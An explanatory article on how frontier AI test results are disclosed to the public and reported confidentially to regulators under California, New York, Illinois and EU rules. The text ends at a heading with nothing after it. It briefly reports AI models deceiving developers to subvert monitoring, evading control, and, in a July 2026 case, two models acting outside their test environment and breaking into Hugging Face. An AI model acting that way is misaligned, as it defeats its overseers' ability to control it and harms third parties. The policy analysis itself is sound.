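# Who sees frontier AI test results: public disclosure and confidential reporting to regulators

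## What are frontier model test results, and who might be shown them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer, the company that trains it, tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually several times between the start of training and release, and often again afterwards. Many people outside the company could use the findings: regulators, security services, firms that build products on the model, academics, competitors, and a few people who want to misuse it. Until recently, developers in the West decided for themselves what to tell each of these groups. California and the European Union now have laws on what developers must disclose, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has required companies to submit public AI services to its internet regulator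 since 2023, while Britain still relies on voluntary agreement.

### What developers test for, and what a test yields

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model can do this in three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. New York's S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same wording. European law covers more risks. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand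 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Under the American statutes, developers must report "critical safety incidents", which can include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A lie told during a test designed to elicit lying is therefore a test result, but not a reportable incident of this kind.

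A single test can produce a score, a method, transcripts, a judgement about risk and a decision about release. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a biology graduate grow a dangerous virus. Its testers write 200 questions about laboratory problems, then give a version of the model without safeguards a search tool and ten attempts at each question. The model gets 70 per cent right, compared with 40 per cent for practising virologists, and this comparison is the score. The method is everything a second team would need to repeat the test, including the questions, tools, prompts and number of attempts. The transcripts record everything the model wrote, including, where it answered well, instructions an attacker could use. People at the company then judge, for instance, that the score crosses the company's own threshold for serious biological risk. Finally, the company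 might decide to release the model with filters, delay it or keep it for internal use.

The parts of a test result differ in what they reveal and how much harm they could do. A score is hard to interpret on its own, because a low one may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers spent only an afternoon on it and gave it no tools. The UK government's guide to good practice for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), therefore suggests reporting details such as the time and resources spent, the evaluators' expertise and independence, the access they had, and the expected limits of their tests. It treats summary results of dangerous-capability tests as suitable for publication, but warns that publishing detailed techniques for drawing out those capabilities may be harmful. Much of the information a sceptical reader needs to check a finding would also help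 an attacker, and most disputes about disclosure involve this overlap.

The test method also matters because a result is evidence of uncertain quality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Someone other than the company that ran the test has to be able to question the result.

### The ladder of audiences

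The developer's own staff are closest to the test results, followed by outside evaluators, who are specialists the developer allows to test the model or check the developer's own tests. The regulator is next, then other agencies with which the regulator may share what it has learned, and finally the public.

The British government's 2023 guide sets out how much detail each audience might receive. Developers could share complete information with the central government bodies responsible for AI, which could pass parts of it on to others. Some information, such as the cybersecurity measures that protect a model during development, might go straight to the security agencies. Independent evaluators might need much of what governments receive, depending on the case. Other AI companies would get less, mainly lessons about process, and the public would get summaries of risk assessments, high-level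 accounts of incidents, and an overview of test results. The government presented these as options and wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". The guide is still useful because later laws can be read as choices about which of these disclosures to make compulsory.

These audiences do not form a strict order. According to the guide, evaluators need versions of the model without safeguards, the ability to train it further, access to related models for comparison, and enough time to do their work properly. An evaluator with this access may understand a model better than a regulator who reads a summary, and may have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Publication differs in kind from the other forms of disclosure because nobody can choose who reads a web page, whereas officials can hold security clearances and owe a duty of confidence. But only publication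 reaches experts whom no agency thought to consult.

### Audience, detail and timing

People who argue over whether a company or a law is "transparent" often treat three questions as one: who sees a finding, in how much detail, and when. For example, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says California goes further than the EU on transparency because developers must post their safety rules publicly instead of submitting them privately to regulators. That is fair as a claim about who sees the rules, but it doesn't address the level of detail, and a private report can easily contain more than a public one.

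The timing of disclosure also varies. Under the British scheme, a developer would tell a government before training starts how much computing power and what data it plans to use, which dangerous capabilities it predicts, and what evidence from smaller models shows that the full run is acceptably safe. During training, the government would receive test results at each checkpoint and learn whether any new dangerous capabilities were unexpected. The wider public would receive information only at deployment. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a model, but it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use of models, as a rule every three months.

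A case from the summer of 2026 shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He was objecting to the order in which people found out, so a longer blog post on the same day would not have met his objection.

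### Four kinds of document

The documents used to report and interpret test results have confusingly similar names. A framework is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its models. It states which capabilities the developer would find alarming and what it will do if a model shows them, but it need not contain any test results. A system card is the developer's published account of one model and its tests. California and New York require a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, and both accept a system card in its place. Readers need both the framework and the card, because a card that puts a model below the developer's threshold for biological risk means little unless the reader can find out what that threshold is.

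The Model Report also covers one model, but it goes to the EU's AI Office. Developers submit this detailed account of the model's safety and security if they have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary and lets them show that they meet their legal duties. An incident report follows an event, such as a theft of the model or a loss of control over it, and may be the first sign that earlier test results were wrong.

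### The bodies that receive findings or run tests

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. New York created a new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) dates that hire, a deputy director from the compliance industry, to 21 September 2026. DIGIT can also write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

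The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models across the EU. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to make changes. In China, companies must file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, through its provincial branches before offering them to the Chinese public.

The remaining two bodies are testers more than regulators. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the government's science and technology department and tests models that developers agree to give it access to. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, does similar work under agreements with developers. It was also called an AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

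### From voluntary publication to law

Developers first published system cards by their own choice. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and other companies issued comparable documents. In July 2023 leading American developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their models and share information about risks. Britain asked developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November that year. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also undertook to share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments. These voluntary commitments therefore already distinguished between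 what the public would see and what trusted parties would see, but they set no penalty for a company that published late, in little detail or not at all.

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and require security assessments for services that can sway or mobilise public opinion. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties phased in over the following years.

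In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than the later SB 53, and then, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish information, and outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and incident reports would provide checks on it. SB 53 turned much of this into law on 29 September 2025. The legislature said it acted because the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding. Brookings observes that much of the California law codifies what large companies said they were already doing, and that Anthropic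 endorsed it for that reason. The law was new mainly in that it stopped developers from abandoning these practices and banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

As of 6 December 2026, California's SB 53, the EU's duties on developers of the most advanced models and China's filing rules are all in force, while Britain has no equivalent statute. SB 53 has applied since 1 January, the start date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission states that most of the relevant developers signed the Code of Practice, and that during that year the AI Office received information from them and discussed their practices. The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its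 first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final one, which is much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mentions a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027. For the rest of December, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California but not to New York.

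## What must developers publish in California and New York, and what goes only to the state?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing their models' catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to hold developers accountable. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's text in a database of AI laws. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53.

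A company's duties depend on its revenue and how much computing it uses to train its models. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework, disclose anything about their risk assessments or send the state summaries about internal use. A start-up funded by investors rather than revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish any test results. These duties do not cover models below the computing threshold, however capable they are. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change these thresholds.

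### The published framework

A large developer must write a framework, publish it conspicuously on its website, and then comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
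3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revisiting the framework, and judging when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and tampering;
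8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organising the company so that its staff carry all this out;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

Items 2 to 5 largely determine how readers can later interpret a test result. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and SB 53 sets no minimum. The act also doesn't require companies to hire outside evaluators. A framework must describe the company's approach to using them, but a company that planned to use very few could probably comply by saying so.

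How much detail the description needs is unsettled. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, read the law as requiring a framework to explain which assessments and safeguards the company has in place and why it thinks them adequate. This is a demanding reading of item 4, which calls only for an account of how the company reviews adequacy. Companies have some reason to prefer the looser reading, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, and a vague promise is harder to break. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi wrote with a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice.

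Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for it. Nobody has to approve the change. The 30 days run from the change, so on a literal reading a company could raise a threshold on Monday, release a model under the new threshold on Tuesday and publish both the revised framework and its justification four weeks later. Until then, anyone checking the model's report against the framework on the company's website would be using an outdated version.

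### The report on each released model

Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must include seven items, none of which is about testing: its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

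A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The act requires only summaries of all four, and it does not define "summaries". A developer need not publish its full results, test questions, transcripts, or the amount of effort its testers spent. It must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not their reports. The duty also covers only catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. If a company finds that its model gives bad medical advice to one user in a thousand, SB 53 will not usually oblige it to tell anyone. The legislature encouraged developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports, but expressly did not require it. If a system card contains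 more than the act requires, the company chose to include it, or another law or a contract required it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Sharing it with another firm mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A release to a few paying customers appears to count, since the definition sets no minimum number of users. A company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it and does not have to publish a report on it.

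Such a model can still be dangerous because it may have access to the company's code and computers, and it may have weaker safeguards than the version customers eventually get. Item 10 of the framework exists for this reason, and the Carnegie Endowment links it to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls. The public can read in the framework how a company intends to deal with the problem, but the company reports what it finds to the state.

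Developers send summaries of these findings to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), by default every three months. A developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, without its consent. Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs companies to a secure portal for submitting the summaries. The portal also takes incident reports from developers and the public.

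The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request state documents. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and the reason given in AGORA's copy of the act is that publishing these documents might endanger people or make an incident harder to handle. That is a good reason to withhold some of what a developer might write, such as a description of how a model got past its monitors, but the exemption covers every summary in full, including one reporting that the company looked for problems and found none.

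Other parts of government might not see the internal-use summaries either. The act expressly allows the office and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not include the summaries. From January 2027, the office must also give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised annual report, which covers incidents but not the summaries.

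It is also unclear how closely the office will read the internal-use summaries. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports but not these summaries, and gives it no power to demand the assessments behind them. Ziosi describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, though for internal models the text supports the first part of that description better than the second.

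If a company keeps its best model for its own research for eight months, the state might receive two or three summaries in that time, and the public only the general framework. A company with less than $500 million in revenue need not send the state summaries. If a large developer later releases the model, its transparency report would have to summarise the risk assessments it made of that model under its framework. The wording is broad enough to include the earlier, internal assessments, although a company could argue that it covers only those made for the release. A company that never releases the model never has to publish a report on it.

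The state can also learn about risks and violations from employees. A company may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter. These provisions do not protect disclosures to journalists, and employees' reports to the state are also exempt from public-records requests.

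### An imagined release

Suppose a large developer built the imagined model that beat practising virologists in a biology test, and its programmers start using the model in January. In March the safety team assesses whether the model could evade the company's monitoring, and the company sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. In April an outside biosecurity firm tests the model, which counts as evaluation and so doesn't yet require a public report. On 2 June the company releases the model to customers with a system card that also serves as its transparency report. The clauses below are all in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code.

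| Content of the imagined system card | Clause it meets | Who must publish it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's web address and a contact form | (c)(1)(A) and (B) | Every frontier developer |
| Released on 2 June; works in English, French and Hindi; writes text and draws images | (c)(1)(C) to (E) | Every frontier developer |
| Intended for coding and research; users may not seek help with weapons | (c)(1)(F) and (G) | Every frontier developer |
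| The company assessed whether the model could help a biology graduate grow a dangerous virus | (c)(2)(A) | Large developers |
| The model crossed the company's threshold for serious biological risk | (c)(2)(B) | Large developers |
| An outside biosecurity firm tested the model for two weeks in April | (c)(2)(C) | Large developers |
| The company added filters, as its framework prescribes at that threshold | (c)(2)(D) | Large developers |
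| The model scored 70 per cent, virologists 40 per cent, with a search tool and ten attempts at each question | None that clearly requires it | Nobody |

The last row contains the information another scientist would most want. A summary of results could well include the score, but a company could probably satisfy the clause by stating only that the model crossed the threshold. A careful company would publish the numbers anyway, but others could publish only a few sentences on biological risk.

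In September the company decides its biological threshold was too cautious and raises it. It must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it does not have to reissue the June card unless it also substantially modifies the model.

### False and misleading statements

The public reads the company's own summaries, so their accuracy matters. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it should also cover a company blog post and presumably what a chief executive tells an interviewer on the company's behalf.

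There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the imagined card had put the model well below the biological threshold because the search tool had silently failed during the test. The company would have a good defence if nothing had alerted the testers. But if an engineer had reported the fault a week earlier, the belief of the people who wrote the card would be hard to call reasonable, even if it was sincere.

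Selective summaries are a more difficult case. If the company ran the test twice, once with the search tool and once without, and reported only the lower score, every word of the card might be true. The omission could still make it materially misleading, and a court might well agree, but someone would first have to discover the other run. The public card would not reveal it, and SB 53 itself gives no agency a right to inspect the company's files, though an employee might report it. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, and the chapter contains no other fine.

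### New York's version

New York began with a more demanding bill, which would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors. An amendment removed that requirement before the final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she added a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

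The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly a copy of SB 53. It has the same ten topics, 30-day rule, transparency report contents, four summaries and ban on misleading statements. In most respects a company should be able to publish one framework and one system card for both states, but it should write the framework to meet New York's wording. The RAISE Act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while SB 53 uses "approaches" and omits "in detail". A framework written in general terms might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

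Summaries about internal use go to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, every three months by default, as in California. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, which it does not need in California. The office may pass these summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. It can therefore share findings about unreleased models more widely within New York's government than SB 53 expressly allows in California. New York's act has no counterpart to California's protections for employees who report concerns.

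Whether the public could obtain the summaries depends on a clause that contains a drafting error. The RAISE Act exempts two kinds of document from New York's Freedom of Information Law (article six of the Public Officers Law): incident reports, and reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But section 1421 covers what developers publish, and the duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 1422. The drafters probably worked from California's text, where the duty is in the section on publication, and moved it without correcting the reference. Someone who wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption for assessment reports, read literally, covers nothing. A court would probably reject that argument, because the legislature plainly meant to protect these documents and the same section requires the office to restrict access to them. The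 error doesn't affect copies that the office forwards to another agency, because a separate clause exempts them without mentioning section 1421.

Unlike California, New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement once the act takes effect. The company must give its names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts for official inquiries, and must renew the statement every two years or when something material changes. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. The exemption for incident reports and internal-use summaries does not mention these statements, so the ordinary rules on public records would apply to a request for one. The statement is of little use to anyone looking for test results, because its required contents do not include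 a model's abilities or risks. But the published list will show which companies must publish a framework, which will make a missing one easier to notice.

The list of public documents may also grow, because the office can consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. One example in the act is information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so changing what Californians can read would normally require new legislation.

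### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the same core regulatory template as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favours mandatory transparency as a first step because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Illinois also requires transparency, but it does not rely on developers' word alone. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year.

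The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and a published framework from 1 January 2028. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the outcome.

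The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe or rerun any tests. But the section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check that the developer ran the tests it promised there. In the imagined case, an auditor could compare the system card with the records of both runs of the biology test, which readers of the card could not do.

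The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on the developer's compliance, any material deviations and the reasons for them, its internal controls, and how the audit was done. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The same redacted copy goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General.

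The two state bodies can ask for access to the report, but the same clause lets the developer redact what they see. An auditor hired by the company may therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law. Nothing in the audit section entitles officials to an unredacted copy, though the drafters seem to have expected the state to hold some, because they exempted unredacted copies from the state's Freedom of Information Act, along with any of the auditor's working papers that the state receives.

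Developers must also provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. This should help researchers compare dozens of models, but it doesn't add to what a summary must contain. Developers send internal-use summaries to the emergency management agency on the usual three-month schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the Illinois exemption cites the correct clause.

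California may be moving the same way. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. But SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an outside assessor or auditor, or to have anyone outside the company test a model before release. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations that would change this if the Legislature agreed. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

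## What does the EU AI Office receive that the public does not?

A developer that releases a frontier model in the EU normally sends the AI Office its test results, the methods behind them and samples of the model's outputs. The developer may also have to publish a summary, but for some models it does not have to publish anything about its tests. This arrangement comes mainly from the Code of Practice, because the AI Act leaves the details of reporting open.

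The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

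None of the four is a duty to publish. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but it is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it need not mention any tests. The legal scholars Margoni and King (2026) read the Act as deliberately designed so that "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality" and information essential to public accountability goes to everyone. Test results are among the information treated as confidential.

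### The framework

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers these models. A company that signs it must write a framework, as in California, but this one also has to define measurable tiers of risk for each main danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

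Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. A framework is confirmed when the company completes its internal approvals. The same deadline applies to every update, whereas California allows 30 days to publish a change. Because the company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, the office should have it about a week before release.

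At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and record any times it did not follow the framework. Measure 1.4 covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention this assessment, so the office may have to ask for the company's list of lapses.

### What a Model Report contains

The Model Report begins with a description of the model, under Measure 7.1. The company explains in general terms how it built and trained the model, how people use it, and whether the company uses it to develop or test other models. It also lists the model's versions and provides the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation starts.

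Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks. For the imagined model that beat practising virologists, the company would have to explain why it could still release the model, and how much margin it left in case its testers had underestimated the model or users got round the filters. It would also have to state what would overturn its reasoning, such as a reliable way to switch the filters off, and describe how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators or governments influenced it.

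Measure 7.3 requires the company to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, any comparison with human performance, and how the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The company must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have brought out those full abilities. In the biology example, the report would include the scores and test conditions that SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to publish.

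The company must also give the office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. Officials can use these samples to check the company's interpretation of its own test. Suppose the search tool had failed without the testers noticing. If it failed every time, any of the five transcripts in which the model tried to search would show the fault. If the failure affected one transcript in ten, the chance of seeing it in five random transcripts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The office may ask for a larger random sample, and with 50 transcripts the chance would be above 99 per cent.

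A company that ran a test twice and reported only the lower score would break its commitment to include all relevant results. The AI Office would still have to find out about the other run, but it can demand the company's documents.

The company must also describe in its Model Report the access and resources it gave outside evaluators, or arrange for them to tell the office directly. Under Measure 7.4, it must include any available reports by those evaluators and by outside security reviewers, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a nondisclosure agreement could keep an evaluator's report from the office. If no outsider tested the model, the company must give one of two reasons allowed under the Code: the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

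Some of the remaining contents would interest a competitor as much as a regulator. The company states which attackers its security is meant to withstand and every measure it takes against them. It describes in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems, and how its future models may differ from current ones. Measure 7.5 also requires it to report developments that change the wider risks, such as a technique that makes it easier to train a model across many scattered computers, or a change that makes the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

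The office can also request detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, which Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires separate documentation on every general-purpose model, which the office also receives on request. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their Model Reports.

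### Delivery and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact the report only where national security laws require this. The office does not have to approve the report before the release, so the signatory can submit it and release the model on the same day.

Measure 7.7 also allows a company to delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately hands over an interim report. The interim report must contain the justification for accepting the risks (Measure 7.2) and the information about wider changes (Measure 7.5), but the full test results (Measure 7.3) can wait. If the virology model went on the market on Tuesday 2 June, officials might read the company's reasoning that day but be unable to check it against the methods and transcripts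 until 23 June. SB 53 allows no such delay for its much shorter public report.

The company must update the Model Report when it has reason to think that something has materially undermined its justification, such as the model gaining new tools or being involved in a serious incident or near miss. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before offering the changed version. It must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

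The company must update its reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month.

All these deadlines depend on a model reaching the EU market, so a model that a company only uses internally does not need a Model Report. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission holds that developers must assess and mitigate risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing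 things on the market. The office can learn something about unreleased models from the framework and the six-month plans, but the Code has no counterpart to the regular summaries of internal use that companies send to California.

### The public version

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It sets no deadline for publication. Signatories may remove material to keep their safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. The summarised Model Report must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

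How much the public sees therefore depends largely on when publication counts as necessary. A researcher could argue that it nearly always is, because outside experts may notice an error that the company and the AI Office missed. A company could answer that the office and the outside evaluators already have what they need to assess the risk. The Code doesn't name anyone to decide this, so the company presumably makes the first decision.

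There is also an exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A company compares its new model with a reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or that has since been through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report at the AI Office. The new model qualifies if:

- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
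- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A cheaper, weaker version of the virology model would probably qualify as equally safe. The company would then not have to publish a summary of that version's Model Report, and if all its models qualified, it would not have to publish its framework either. The argument that the version is equally safe goes into the Model Report, so the public can't check it.

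CSET criticised these conditions when the Code came out because they significantly reduce public scrutiny. California's SB 53 has since reduced the problem by requiring large developers to publish whatever the Code allows. Measure 10.2 matters more for companies below California's revenue threshold and for models trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, which the EU rules cover but SB 53 does not.

Under Measure 3.5, the public can also learn about a model from independent researchers. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their riskier models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. If evaluators follow a company's rules for reporting weaknesses, the company must not retaliate against them for publishing and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

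### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, they must in particular protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists other interests to protect, including public and national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. The Code confirms that Article 78 applies to everything signatories send to the AI Office.

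The confidentiality duty in Article 78 has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) nevertheless argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators may disclose only what is "strictly necessary" while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. The first point seems to be a misreading, because "strictly necessary" limits the data that authorities may request, not what they may disclose. Whether an unsupported claim of secrecy is enough depends largely on a separate law on public access to documents.

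People outside the AI Office may also see some of the material. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the office. Under the rules reproduced by Springlex (2025), if the office demands documents from a developer at the panel's request, it may let the panel read them. Another paragraph of *Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality, so a British or Californian regulator might see findings that are withheld from the European public.

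### Could a journalist obtain a Model Report?

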